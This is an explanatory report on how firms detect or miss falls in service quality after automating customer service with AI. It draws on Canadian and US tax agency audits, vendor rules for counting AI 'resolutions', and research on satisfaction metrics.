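# How firms detect, or fail to detect, quality loss after automating frontline service with AI

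## What is service quality, and how could a firm know it has fallen?

Frontline service is the part of an organisation that deals directly with customers' questions, requests and problems, such as a bank's phone line, a shop's chat window or a tax office's enquiry desk. Each call, chat or message from a customer is a contact, and one problem may cause several contacts. Firms have been moving this work from people to machines for decades, largely to save on staff, and in the last few years they have begun to use AI that can hold a conversation. The saving on wages soon appears in the accounts, but a fall in service quality may not show up anywhere, so a firm can believe for a long time that it serves its customers as well as before.

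### From phone menus to AI agents

In 1964 IBM introduced machines that let a caller key in an enquiry on a touch-tone telephone and hear the reply from a mainframe computer. They were an early form of the phone menu, or interactive voice response (IVR) system. A phone menu answers the call, offers spoken options, and then either handles the request, for instance by reading out a bank balance, or passes the caller to a person. With web self-service, customers log in and track a parcel or change their address themselves.

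Scripted chatbots present help-page content in a chat window. Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, answers common questions about taxes and benefits but cannot help with a person's own account. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada asked Charlie six tax questions for its audit *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), and Charlie answered two accurately. Publicly available AI tools answered five of the six accurately, but six questions are too few for a reliable ranking.

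An AI agent talks with customers and can also act, for example by issuing a refund or changing an account. It can therefore move money by mistake, in addition to misinforming customers as a scripted chatbot might. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 58% of those who use generative AI had used it to complete a task for them. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that scholars have given much less attention to designing services in which one AI agent must both manage the conversation and carry out actions in the firm's systems.

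Most firms have not yet replaced their staff on any scale. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports another Gartner survey, of 275 service leaders, in which 21% said their organisations had cut human staff because of AI. Those organisations cut an average of 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months. About 7% of all the leaders said they had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to. Gartner's analysts suspect that some firms cut jobs because of what they expected from AI, before it had shown results. The survey does not measure what happened to customers after the cuts.

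### Four parts of quality

A service is a performance that the firm produces while the customer is consuming it, so nobody can inspect it in advance, as a factory can measure a bolt before shipping it. Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1985) started from this problem in their influential paper, *A Conceptual Model of Service Quality and Its Implications for Future Research*. They argued that customers judge a service by comparing what they expected with what they got, and that they judge how the firm treated them as well as the result.

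That account explains why customers are pleased or annoyed, but it is less useful for finding losses in quality, because customers often cannot judge the service they received. Somebody who gets a courteous, confident and wrong answer about a tax deadline may hang up satisfied and learn of the mistake months later, when the penalty notice arrives. A definition of quality that covers this case has to include things the customer cannot see at the time. This wider definition has four parts: whether the firm solved the problem correctly, how much time and effort this took the customer, whether the customer could reach help at all, and whether the treatment was fair and safe.

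An answer must be complete to count as correct, because it can be true and still leave out the form the caller needed to send. When the Canadian auditors called the tax agency with general questions about business tax, 54% of the answers were accurate and only 31% were complete.

Customer effort includes waiting, explaining the problem again after a transfer, and calling back the next week. The customer bears this effort, so it doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. In *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a bill on the subject, the California Senate Judiciary Committee writes that companies save the expense of a human worker while customers waste time on problems a person could have settled in five minutes. The analysis doesn't measure how often this happens, and a trade union sponsored the bill. Still, wherever automation shifts work to customers, the firm's cost per contact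 can fall because customers are doing more.

Access differs from waiting time, because a caller who never gets through has no waiting time to record. Customers care about access. In Gartner's survey, half of them said that generative AI makes service easier, and 87% said that a company using it must offer a way to reach a person. The California bill has become law and will make access a legal duty from 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As the law firm FKKS summarises it in *California legislation end of session check in*, these businesses must let customers ask for a person during business hours, and must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day. They must also disclose when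 the customer is talking to a chatbot. These duties don't cover whether the person who answers gives the right answer.

Fairness and safety are the parts of service quality that managers most easily forget. Two customers with the same claim should get the same refund. A stranger should not be able to talk his way into a customer's account, and the firm should not freeze it by mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues interviewed 14 executives at four large American service firms and held 12 group discussions with customers. Privacy was a central concern in every group that discussed banking or share dealing, but the executives rarely mentioned it. All four firms had formal standards, and the study's examples concern how quickly calls were answered and how often statements contained errors. The study is small and four decades old, so it cannot show how common such oversights are today, but it does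 show how they arise when managers decide what to count based on what they believe customers want.

The four parts can move in opposite directions, as they did at the Canada Revenue Agency. At the time of an earlier audit, in 2017, the agency's standard was to answer 80% of calls within two minutes. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that, to meet this standard, the agency blocked a large number of calls, giving callers a busy signal or a message to go to the website or try again later. Blocking calls made access worse but shortened the wait for people who got through, and the standard counted only those people.

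An AI system can improve one part of service quality while making another worse. It answers immediately at any hour, but if it is wrong more often than the staff were, measures of speed will not show it. This does not always happen. In a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found faster service with no significant change in repeat contacts or customer ratings. But a firm cannot infer one part of quality from another, so anyone reading a report of "better service" needs to ask which part improved.

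### How a loss becomes known

Between a badly served customer and a manager who does something about it lies a chain of events:

1. The firm serves a customer badly.
2. The customer leaves a trace, such as a second call, a complaint, a low rating or a closed account.
3. The firm records the trace.
4. The record moves a figure that the firm follows.
5. Somebody reads the figure and recognises a fall in quality.
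6. Somebody with the authority to change the service acts.

The chain can break at any point after the bad service itself. The Canadian tax agency is again the best example, because auditors could listen to recordings and published what they found, which private firms rarely allow. Human staff gave the answers in those recordings and in the auditors' own test calls, so the breaks below are not unique to AI.

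Some customers who are badly served leave no evidence of it. A caller who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain, and one who gives up may pay a bill he did not owe. Other evidence is lost unless someone records it at the time. In 2017 the agency's telephone system could not record calls, and its quality checks did not assess whether the information given to callers was accurate, so nobody could check afterward.

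By 2024–25 the agency had recordings and a satisfaction survey, and it reported that 77% of callers were satisfied. The auditors objected that the survey covered less than 2% of answered calls and left out everyone who had failed to reach a member of staff. The second objection is stronger. The agency received more than 32 million calls that year. Its staff answered about ten million, and it sent some 8.6 million to the automated service without offering a person. Two percent of ten million calls would be 200,000 surveys, enough to estimate average satisfaction among callers who reached staff if the sample is fair, but surveying more of them would not have captured the views of everyone else.

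Even when a firm records its staff's errors, its quality score may not reflect them. Reviewers at the Canada Revenue Agency listened to calls and scored them, and since 2019 the agency had reported rates of accuracy and call quality above 87%. The auditors found that a reviewer had marked one call as accurate after assessing a single answer, when the others were wrong. In the auditors' own test calls, only 17% of the answers to individuals' general tax questions were accurate. The agency replied in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) that this result rested on 50 calls, and that general enquiries make up roughly 20% of the calls it receives. The reply is partly fair. When the auditors sampled the agency's recordings, accuracy was 50% for general questions from individuals and 93% for questions about the caller's own account. The agency's overall figure may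 therefore have been roughly right, but it did not show managers how often staff answered individuals' general questions wrongly.

Someone also has to interpret the figures, and even figures from the same agency can conflict. The agency's own data show that complaints about the service from its contact centres rose by 145% between 2021–22 and 2024–25. That rise would have worried a manager who saw it, but a manager who looked only at the agency's 77% figure might have thought the service was doing fairly well.

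The last break is the most discouraging because the organisation already knows about the error. The auditors found cases in which a reviewer had spotted a wrong answer and nobody acted to correct what the caller had been told. In 2024–25 the agency spent over 130,000 hours reviewing calls, which led to 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training, less than half an hour a year for each member of staff. Accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of a staff member's performance score, while keeping to the schedule and the length of calls counted for 45%. A supervisor who followed those weights would have had little reason to focus on a wrong answer if it was given quickly.

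To know that service has become worse, and not just that it is bad today, a firm needs an earlier measurement of the same thing. In 2019–20 the tax agency replaced its two-minute standard with a 15-minute one and lowered the share of calls that had to meet it from 80% to 65%. It had also brought in a new telephone system meant to eliminate blocked calls. The percentages from before and after are not comparable, because they measure different standards for different sets of callers. Firms that automate often have this problem, since the new system usually comes with new definitions and a new dashboard, and the old measurements stop just when the firm needs them for comparison.

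### An invented firm and two kinds of loss

The examples from here on use a hypothetical firm that receives 100,000 contacts a month. People used to handle all of them. Now an AI system closes 70,000, mostly easy ones such as a forgotten password or a late parcel, and people handle the other 30,000, mostly hard ones such as a disputed charge or the account of a customer who has died.

"Closes" here means only that the contact ended without the customer reaching a person. The customer may have had the problem solved or may have given up. The 100,000 contacts can also come from fewer than 100,000 customers, since one customer may contact the firm several times. If the AI system starts to give worse answers, some people will come back, and the firm may attribute the extra contacts to a busy month.

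Automation has also changed the case mix, the blend of easy and hard problems in a set of contacts, for both the staff and the AI system. Because the easy contacts now go to the AI system, staff spend longer on the average contact and probably get lower ratings, even if each of them works as well as before. The same shift improves the AI system's figures. A firm therefore can't learn much about which would serve a given customer better by comparing the two sets of figures.

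The AI system could make service worse in one of two ways. In the first, each of its 70,000 contacts takes the customer one minute longer than it should. In the second, 69,930 contacts go well, but the system wrongly freezes the accounts of 70 customers, who each spend 1,000 minutes, nearly 17 hours, getting their money back. Customers lose 70,000 minutes in total either way. The equal totals are misleading because the second loss falls on a few people who could miss rent while their accounts are frozen, whereas losing one minute is only a nuisance.

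The two losses also leave different traces. Hardly anyone complains about an extra minute, but a timer on every contact will detect it because the average rises by a minute. The timer is of little use for the frozen accounts. Most of the 17 hours pass outside the original contact, in other queues, at a branch or on the phone to a landlord, and the 70 contacts that began the trouble are one in a thousand of those the system closed. Some may even have been short. If the same system saves the other customers a little time, the average improves in the month when the accounts freeze. Someone who read the 70 cases together would see the fault within an afternoon, provided that the customers had complained and the complaints had reached that person.

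## What do firms measure, and what does each number leave out?

Call centres mostly use the same measures. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improving IRS Telephone Service* (2024), a review by an independent office within the US tax agency (the Internal Revenue Service, or IRS), lists the eleven that call-centre specialists most often recommend. Seven concern the speed and flow of calls, such as how long callers wait and how busy the staff are. The others are the share of problems solved on the first contact, two survey scores, and complaints. None of the eleven measures whether the answer was right, so an organisation that wants to know has to add its own check, as the Canadian tax agency did with its call reviews.

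### Speed and cost

Average handle time is the average time staff spend on a call, including holds and the notes they write up afterwards. Managers use it to plan shifts. A centre that expects 1,000 calls a day at six minutes each needs at least 100 hours of staff time. The measure leaves out the time a caller waits for someone to pick up, and it counts a repeat call as a new call. A clerk who gives a hasty answer in three minutes and spends another three when the customer rings back therefore has a lower average than a colleague who settles the matter in five.

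Average speed of answer is the total waiting time of answered calls divided by the number of answered calls. It helps managers see whether enough people are on shift. Like the Canadian tax agency's two-minute standard, it counts only the callers who get through. If staff answer five callers after two minutes and five after twelve, the average is seven minutes, but it falls to two if the second five hang up before anyone answers.

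Counting an AI system's instant replies as answered contacts also distorts the average wait. Suppose every customer of the invented firm used to wait five minutes. Now the AI system answers 70,000 of the 100,000 contacts instantly, and the 30,000 that still go to a person wait ten minutes. The average wait falls to three minutes, so the firm can report faster service even though customers who need a person wait twice as long.

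Many centres instead report a service level, the share of calls they answer within a set time. The usual industry target is 80% within 20 seconds, but organisations choose their own limits. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, Florida's revenue department reported answering 32% of calls within 20 seconds, Iowa's 67% within five minutes, and Arizona's 18% within 15 minutes. Florida's percentage is less than half of Iowa's, but its time limit is one-fifteenth as long, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

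The abandonment rate is the share of callers who hang up before they reach a person, and the industry standard is about 6%. Whether it includes everyone whom the average speed of answer misses depends on when a call begins to count. Utah's main tax line reported 4%, but it counts only callers who have entered the queue and ignores those who hang up within 30 seconds. Arizona reported that 63% of calls disconnected before the queue and 32% disconnected in it. The 32% must be a share of the calls that reached the queue, because only then do the figures match the 25% of calls that the department answered. A rule like Utah's would leave out the 63%. Some of those callers probably heard what they needed in a recorded message, but a count of disconnected calls doesn't distinguish them from people who gave up in the menu.

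### Containment, escalation and repeat contact

The containment rate, the share of contacts that end in the automated system without reaching a person, also leaves out what happened to the customer. It is useful for planning, since a firm that expects 70% of its contacts to stay with the system can work out how many people it needs for the rest. Many firms call the same figure the deflection rate, although Microsoft's documentation notes that each organisation defines deflection differently. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, counts every conversation that does not end in escalation as deflected, even one that ends with the bot's default reply to questions it has not understood.

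Suppose that 50,000 of the 70,000 contacts the AI system closes at the invented firm end with the problem solved. In another 12,000 the customer comes back within a week, and in the remaining 8,000 the customer gives up. Containment is 70%, and it would still be 70% if the system had solved every problem or none. Failures can even raise containment if customers come back. If the 12,000 returns are added to the original 100,000 contacts and the system closes those too, it has closed 82,000 of 112,000, or 73%.

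The escalation rate is the share of contacts that the automated system transfers to a person. Firms use it to identify what the system cannot do, but a high rate may also mean that the system is properly cautious. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, the manual for a tool with which firms build AI agents, therefore separates three kinds of escalation: those required by a business rule, such as when a customer wants to transfer more than $25,000; those that occur after the system has failed several times; and those the customer requests. These categories leave out customers who wanted a person but never found out how to reach one. Microsoft also records an escalation when the system starts the transfer, whether or not anyone answers.

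First-contact resolution is the share of problems a firm solves the first time a customer gets in touch. The Taxpayer Advocate Service recommended that the IRS start measuring it, as many other organisations already do. Arizona reported 77%, North Carolina 80% and Utah's collections line 92%. These figures leave out people who never got through. Arizona answered a quarter of its calls, so if its 77% refers to answered calls, fewer than one in five incoming calls reached a person and settled the matter. The review's researchers also approached companies in several industries, but only one gave them figures, on condition of anonymity. It supports patients who use a well-known drug, and it solved 73% of callers' problems on the first call and answered about half of its calls.

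To calculate first-contact resolution, a firm must either ask customers whether it solved their problem or track whether they return. The repeat contact rate uses the second method. It is the share of contacts that are followed by another from the same customer about the same problem within a set number of days. At the invented firm, it would miss the 8,000 customers who give up, and it would count all 12,000 who come back only if the firm could match a customer's chat on Monday to their phone call on Thursday. If the set period is too short, the rate would also miss customers who were promised a refund within five days and call back when it doesn't arrive.

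### How AI vendors count a "resolution"

The resolution rate is the number of contacts counted as solved, divided by either all contacts or only those the AI system handled. Its meaning depends on the rule for counting a contact as solved. Several vendors now charge for each resolution, so they publish their rules in some detail.

Re:amaze's *How AI Agent Resolutions Are Counted and Billed* has the loosest rule, counting any conversation that the AI agent handles without escalating as a resolution. This is the same measure as containment. Most vendors require a little more, but many satisfied customers leave without confirming that their problem was solved, so counting only confirmed resolutions would miss many successes. Vendors therefore usually count a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying, then subtract some of the failures.

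Fin, an AI agent from the company formerly called Intercom, counts two kinds of resolution, according to its help pages. A resolution is confirmed when the customer writes "that helped", and "assumed" when the customer goes quiet for 24 hours after Fin's last answer. A firm using Fin pays $0.99 for either. It also pays when a customer is frustrated with the answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person.

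Two exceptions make the rule fairer. Fin does not count a conversation as resolved if the customer fails to answer a clarifying question, and it deducts a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation, even after the billing period has ended. But a user on the company's forum noted in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) that the deduction misses a customer who decides the answer didn't help and emails three days later.

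Salesforce's own Help Agent went on sale in July 2026 at $2 per resolution. *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports how the company counts a resolution, as explained by Prasad Raje, a senior vice-president there. The conversation must have at least two turns of messages, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. If the customer says nothing more and does not ask for a person, the problem counts as resolved after only two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone. When asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said the company has "no visibility into why or what they do next". Salesforce's launch announcement had promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but under the rule Raje described, the customer has to express that unhappiness before leaving.

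Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a training page for managers, counts sessions that time out, by default after two hours, as "abandoned". The same silent customer could therefore count as a failure on a firm's dashboard and a success on its bill. The page also defines the deflection rate as the share of sessions that ended without escalation, and the escalation rate as the share that escalated, so the two should add up to 100%. In its example of a fictional resort, they are 38% and 42%. This may just be an error in the example, but a manager who saw these figures on a real dashboard would have trouble knowing what happened in the other 20% of sessions.

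Salesforce tracks eight figures for its own help site, including satisfaction, handoffs to staff and the number of customers who ask for a person immediately. It counts an interaction as resolved if it ended without a handoff, and separately counts the cases in which customers confirmed that the problem was solved. Tracking both is good practice because a wide gap between them would be a warning. The launch announcement gives only one figure, a 70% resolution rate across 4.3 million inquiries. If the company used its help-site definition, that 70% is a containment rate, meaning the share of inquiries that ended without a handoff.

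Zendesk waits the longest before counting a conversation as resolved, and checks the most. After 72 hours without a message from the customer, a language model assesses whether the AI agent met the request. Zendesk calls the conversation a "verified resolution" if it passes and a "contained resolution" if it fails. Clients pay only for verified resolutions, but the headline figure, the automated resolution rate, is less strict. Until May 2026 it was verified resolutions divided by all conversations. Since then it has included contained resolutions too, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). Suppose that the invented firm's 12,000 returning customers all end up with a person, and that the language model correctly fails the 8,000 conversations in which customers gave up. The firm's rate rises from 50% to 58% on the day of the change, although nothing has changed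 for customers. Zendesk warned clients to expect a rise and recalculated up to two years of past figures, so the dashboard trend is consistent, but a manager who compares the new rate with a figure on a slide from April will still see an improvement.

The table below shows the results of applying different rules to the 70,000 contacts that the invented firm's AI system closes. The first row assumes that two in five customers whose problem was solved say so. The fourth row assumes that a quarter of the customers who return do so in the same chat.

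| What the firm counts as solved | Contacts | Share of the 70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms | 20,000 | 29% |
| **Problem really solved** | **50,000** | **71%** |
| Silence, minus everyone who returns within a week | 58,000 | 83% |
| Silence, minus those who return to the same chat | 67,000 | 96% |
| No transfer to a person | 70,000 | 100% |

Even the careful version of the silence rule, which excludes every customer who returns, counts 58,000 contacts as solved when only 50,000 were. The other 8,000, about one in seven, came from customers who gave up. A longer waiting period won't correct this, because these customers are not coming back.

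Checking the content of the conversation could identify these failures. Ada, another vendor, counts a resolution only if its grading system finds the AI agent's replies relevant, accurate and safe, and no person had to step in. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* likewise requires a complete answer and the approval of an AI judge. These rules are better than relying on silence alone, but they need a very accurate grader. Ada first used OpenAI's GPT-4 for grading, and OpenAI quotes Ada as finding 80–90% agreement between the grader and a person who read the same conversation. At that rate, the 58,000 conversations would produce between 5,800 and 11,600 disagreements, about as many as the 8,000 failures the firm is looking for. Newer models may well do better, but neither a person nor a model can tell from a transcript whether the promised refund arrived.

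Comparisons between vendors' resolution rates also depend on which conversations each vendor counts. Ada is moving to an assessment that excludes spam, bare greetings and messages unrelated to the firm's business, which is reasonable and raises the rate. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a marketing piece, cautions buyers that resolving 85% of password resets is a different job from resolving 65% of all customer questions.

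### Opinion and review

A satisfaction score (CSAT) is the average rating given by customers who answer a survey after a contact, usually on a five-point scale. Some firms instead report the share who chose one of the two highest ratings, which researchers call the top-2-box score. Firms use these surveys to learn how customers felt while they still remember the contact. The score leaves out everyone who doesn't answer, which can be nearly everyone. The response rate for the IRS's main telephone survey was about 1.9%. The score also depends on which part of the contact the survey asks about. In 2024, callers to Arizona's revenue department gave it 4.5 out of 5 for the service of the person they had just spoken to, 3.9 for whether the call had resolved their concerns, and 3.4 for the wait.

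The Net Promoter Score (NPS) comes from one question, which asks customers how likely they are to recommend the firm on a scale from 0 to 10. People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and the rest are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. A firm with 50% promoters and 20% detractors scores 30, and so does a firm with 30% promoters and no detractors, though the first has a larger share of unhappy customers. Fred Reichheld, a consultant at Bain & Company, developed the score to forecast a firm's growth. The question covers the whole firm, including its prices and products, so the score can easily fail to show that the help desk has gotten worse.

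To calculate a customer effort score, a firm asks customers how hard they had to work to get their problem dealt with, and averages the answers. The score can reveal tiresome steps, such as having to explain everything again after a transfer. But it has the same gaps as any survey, and a customer who easily got a wrong answer will still give a good rating.

In a quality review, a reviewer rather than the customer scores a sample of contacts against a checklist. The score is the share of points earned, and supervisors use it mainly to coach staff. Software can now review contacts too. Microsoft's tool grades a sample of the AI agent's answers for completeness, relevance and "groundedness", which means whether an answer is based on the sources it was supposed to use. Salesforce's tool has a similar "answer faithfulness" score, from 0 to 1, for how closely a response follows the firm's help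 articles. This score doesn't measure whether the articles are correct, so an AI agent that repeats an outdated fee from one of them gets full marks.

The complaint rate is the number of complaints divided by the number of contacts. Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, such as the frozen accounts at the invented firm. But the count leaves out unhappy customers who do not complain, and it depends on what staff choose to log. The Taxpayer Advocate Service notes that most call centres underreport complaint calls. The industry standard of 13% is the share of callers who would themselves describe their call as a complaint.

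Churn is the number of customers who leave during a period divided by the number the firm had at the start. It is the measure closest to revenue, and it records what customers did. But it is slow to show a problem, and it combines departures caused by bad service with those caused by high prices or house moves. It also misses dissatisfied people who can't leave, such as taxpayers and customers still bound by a long contract. Even if all 70 of the invented firm's customers with frozen accounts left, churn would barely change at a firm with tens of thousands of customers.

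### What the scores predict

Using customers of 93 firms in 18 industries, De Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel (2015) tested in *The predictive ability of different customer feedback metrics for retention* whether survey scores give early warning that customers will leave. According to MeasuringU, a research consultancy, about 6,600 people rated Dutch firms for satisfaction, effort and willingness to recommend. Two years later, 1,308 of them reported which of those firms they still used, and about 27% of the customer relationships had ended.

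In the study by de Haan and colleagues, top-2-box satisfaction best predicted which customers stayed, and the effort score had "little to no predictive power", according to the abstract quoted by The Financial Brand. The best measure varied by industry. The ranking of satisfaction above NPS means little because the two were so close. De Haan and colleagues put the certainty of being the best measure at 49.6% for top-2-box satisfaction and 49.1% for NPS, in a passage quoted by Genroe, a customer-feedback consultancy. Most participants didn't answer the second survey, and those who did may differ from the rest. The poor result for effort is no reason for a firm to stop asking about it, because a customer who spends an evening on the phone to his bank loses that time even if he doesn't change banks.

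Research on company results also favours measuring satisfaction. *The Value of Different Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Metrics* compared six measures from the American Customer Satisfaction Index, a national survey, with firms' performance between 1994 and 2000. Average satisfaction best predicted performance, and the top-2-box score, the share of customers who chose one of the top two ratings, also did well. Even average satisfaction may be a weak predictor, however, and *Linking Customer Loyalty to Growth* describes the links between satisfaction, customers' behaviour and financial results as modest.

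The dispute over NPS began in 2003, when Reichheld claimed it was the one number a firm needed to grow. Baehre, O'Dwyer and colleagues recount in *The use of Net Promoter Score (NPS) to predict sales growth* that managers adopted it almost at once and academics quickly rejected it. Reichheld had compared scores with past growth, used simple correlations, and looked at each firm's score at only one point in time. Sharp's *Net Promoter Score (NPS) Does Not Predict Growth* quotes a later *Journal of Marketing* study that found no support for the claim that NPS was the most reliable indicator of growth.

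Sharp goes too far in calling the net promoter score (NPS) "fake science". *Taking the measure of net promoter score* found that, in most product categories, NPS matched the word of mouth people reported hearing. MeasuringU reviewed the research and concluded that NPS and satisfaction predict growth about equally well. The critics are right that NPS is no better a predictor than satisfaction, but a firm that already uses it would gain little by switching.

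Both scores are poor tests of a newly automated help desk. These studies compare scores with retention, growth or word of mouth, but customers misled by a wrong answer will stay, buy and recommend the firm as before until they discover the mistake.

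## What did earlier phone and web automation do to service, and did the figures show it?

Some customers stay with a firm only because leaving is inconvenient, and self-service can make leaving harder. A firm that automates may therefore keep more of its customers without serving them any better. Researchers found signs of this at an American bank in the early 2000s. Since then, the IRS and the US Social Security Administration have sent millions of callers to automated systems, and auditors have published how the two agencies calculate their figures. Those figures mostly cover callers who reached staff, so they are little help in judging whether the others got the help they needed.

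### Customers who stay because leaving is hard

Buell, Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck?*, studied 26,924 randomly selected customers of a large American bank. They knew how many transactions each customer made in 2003 with tellers, with phone staff, and through cash machines, an automated phone line, online banking and online bill payment. An interviewer phoned each customer within a day of a branch visit to ask how satisfied they were with the bank overall. About 6% of the customers no longer had an account at the end of 2004.

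Customers who relied more on self-service were neither more nor less satisfied than the rest. Buell and colleagues estimated that a customer who did everything through online banking and bill payment was about 3.3 percentage points more likely to stay with the bank than one who did everything with staff. The gap was almost the same among equally satisfied customers, so satisfaction doesn't explain it. Cash machines and the phone line made no detectable difference to whether customers stayed. A customer who pays bills online would have to enter the details of each bill again at another bank, whereas cash machines work much the same everywhere.

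The researchers inferred how hard it was for customers to leave from the retention that satisfaction could not explain, rather than measuring it. People who take the trouble to set up bill payment may also seldom change banks anyway. Still, the bank would have been wrong to treat its online customers' loyalty as evidence that they liked its website.

The study also contains an early example of misleading case mix. Customers who used the phone staff more were much less satisfied than those who used tellers. The bank's executives suggested that people phoned the staff when they had a problem. A manager who took the ratings at face value might have automated the phone line, taking staff away from the customers who most needed them.

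*Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels* (Campbell and Frei, 2009), a second study at what seems to be the same bank, examined whether online banking saved money. It compared 40,027 customers who started using online banking in 2006 with 40,027 similar customers who had enrolled but never used it. The new users used cash machines and the automated phone line less, as the bank had hoped, but they used branches and the call centre more, and their total number of transactions rose substantially. Campbell and Frei estimated that the average cost of serving them rose, and found that their short-term profitability fell. In a separate sample of 100,000 customers, those who used online banking were more likely to still be with the bank one, two and three years later.

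The extra calls and visits do not necessarily mean service was bad, since people who check their accounts more often may find more to ask about. But the bank would not have seen the cost in its own figures, because it calculated each customer's profitability using an average cost for each type of account. A customer who called every week appeared to cost no more than one who never called. Campbell and Frei had to estimate the cost of the additional contacts themselves.

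### The IRS's level of service

For more than two decades the IRS judged its phone service mainly by one percentage, which it called the level of service:

level of service = calls answered by staff ÷ calls routed to staff

The phone system routes each call to staff or to an automated response, depending on the menu options the caller chooses, and there is generally no key to press for a person. The formula includes only calls routed to staff, so calls sent to automation and calls abandoned before joining a queue count as neither successes nor failures.

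In the 2024 filing season (January to mid-April), the IRS routed about 10.3 million calls on its main lines to staff. They answered 9.0 million, and the agency reported an 88% level of service. But the IRS received 39.9 million calls in all, and staff answered 12.4 million of them, or 31%. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Fiscal Year 2025 Objectives Report to Congress* (2024) gives these figures. The advocate has long criticised the level-of-service measure.

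The gap between the two percentages varies widely from line to line. The table shows six of the ten lines that taxpayers called most that season. The published 88% excludes the lines marked with an asterisk, which are outside the main group.

| Phone line | Calls received | Share answered by staff | Level of service | Average hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund hotline | 8.3 million | 1% | 77% | 6 minutes |
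| Individual income tax | 6.9 million | 30% | 87% | 4 minutes |
| Payment plans and unpaid balances* | 3.7 million | 42% | 42% | 23 minutes |
| Identity checks on suspended returns* | 3.0 million | 16% | 17% | 20 minutes |
| Automated Collection System* | 2.1 million | 19% | 33% | 10 minutes |
| Tax professionals | 1.1 million | 85% | 95% | 2 minutes |

The gap between the two percentages is widest on the refund hotline. Staff answered about 80,000 of its 8.3 million calls, or about 1%, but 77% of the calls routed to them. The system must therefore have routed only about 104,000 calls to staff, so the 77% describes roughly one call in 80. On the payment-plan line the two percentages are the same, which suggests that the system sent nearly every caller to staff.

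Sending refund calls to automation may have done little harm. The advocate presumes that the IRS did it because staff could see no more than taxpayers could find in the agency's online refund tracker. Many callers probably got the refund date they wanted and hung up satisfied, but others may have learned nothing about why their refund was late. The level of service formula excludes both kinds of call, so the result would have been the same whatever the share of each.

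The 31% is also misleading. It understates the share of taxpayers who got help, because it counts calls rather than people. A taxpayer who hangs up twice and gets through on the third attempt has been served, but staff answered only one of that person's three calls. A caller who is satisfied with a recording also lowers the percentage. Neither percentage shows the true share of taxpayers who got help.

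The gap between reported service and what callers received existed before 2024. *Measuring the Taxpayer Experience*, a blog post by the National Taxpayer Advocate, put the IRS's reported level of service for 2018 at about 80%, while staff had answered 32% of the calls to the main lines. The advocate noted that callers could not indicate whether an automated message had settled their question, and if it hadn't, they had to start again because they could not move to another option. Of the people who called, 46% had already tried the agency's online self-service and still needed help.

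Under this formula, the figure can also rise when nobody gets more help. If the IRS had sent another million of the 10.3 million calls to automation in 2024, and staff had answered the same 9.0 million, the level of service would have risen from 88% to about 97%.

Changing which phone lines count toward the published figure has a similar effect. In the 2017 fiscal year, the IRS moved its line for payment plans and unpaid balances, which had received 10.4 million calls the year before, out of the main group used for that figure. Service on that line got slightly worse, but the published figure rose from 53% to 77%. The National Taxpayer Advocate attributes the rise to the move but does not calculate how much of it came from changes on other lines.

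### The auditors' objections and the agency's defence

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined the measure in *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times Do Not Fully Reflect...* (2025). The 88% figure covered 33 of the agency's 60 staffed lines. Across all 60, the level of service was 63% and the average wait was eight minutes, compared with the three minutes the IRS publicised. Callers to the lines for unpaid taxes and other compliance matters waited 19 minutes on average.

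Service also varied by season. The IRS moves employees onto the phones for the filing season and moves them back afterward. On the main lines, the level of service was 92% in January 2024, 48% in June, and 65% for the whole fiscal year.

TIGTA also found that the average wait understates how long some callers spend in queues. When one employee transfers a caller to another, the system counts the second wait as a new one. A taxpayer who waits nine minutes across three queues may therefore enter the average as three waits of three minutes. About a third of calls in the 2024 fiscal year were transferred at least once with the problem still unsolved. All of these figures come from the IRS's own reports, which TIGTA could not check because it had no access to the underlying phone data.

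The auditors recommended that the IRS publicise the level of service and average waits for all staffed lines throughout the year. The IRS rejected both recommendations, arguing that most people call the main helpline, that publishing waits for more than a hundred lines would confuse the public, and that keeping them up to date would be a burden. It also replied that the level of service gives no information about taxpayers' experience when they call.

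The argument about confusion is more convincing for a list of a hundred waiting times than for a single average across all lines, which the agency's operations centre already calculated. The other argument is harder to reconcile with how the IRS had used the figure. In April 2024 its commissioner told a Senate committee that the agency had exceeded its goals for the season, and cited the level of service on the main lines. The IRS also points out that it can't replace the level of service in its budget on its own, because the Treasury and the White House budget office decide which measures appear there. As TIGTA replied, that does not prevent the IRS from publishing other figures.

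Managers can still use the measure to judge whether enough employees are on shift. It fell to 15% in the 2022 filing season, when a pandemic backlog had driven millions of people to call and average waits on the main lines reached 28 minutes. The IRS then hired about 5,000 more phone staff, who helped the agency answer 3.2 million more calls in fiscal 2024 than in the year before. The rise to 88% therefore reflected a real improvement for callers whom the system routed to staff on the main lines.

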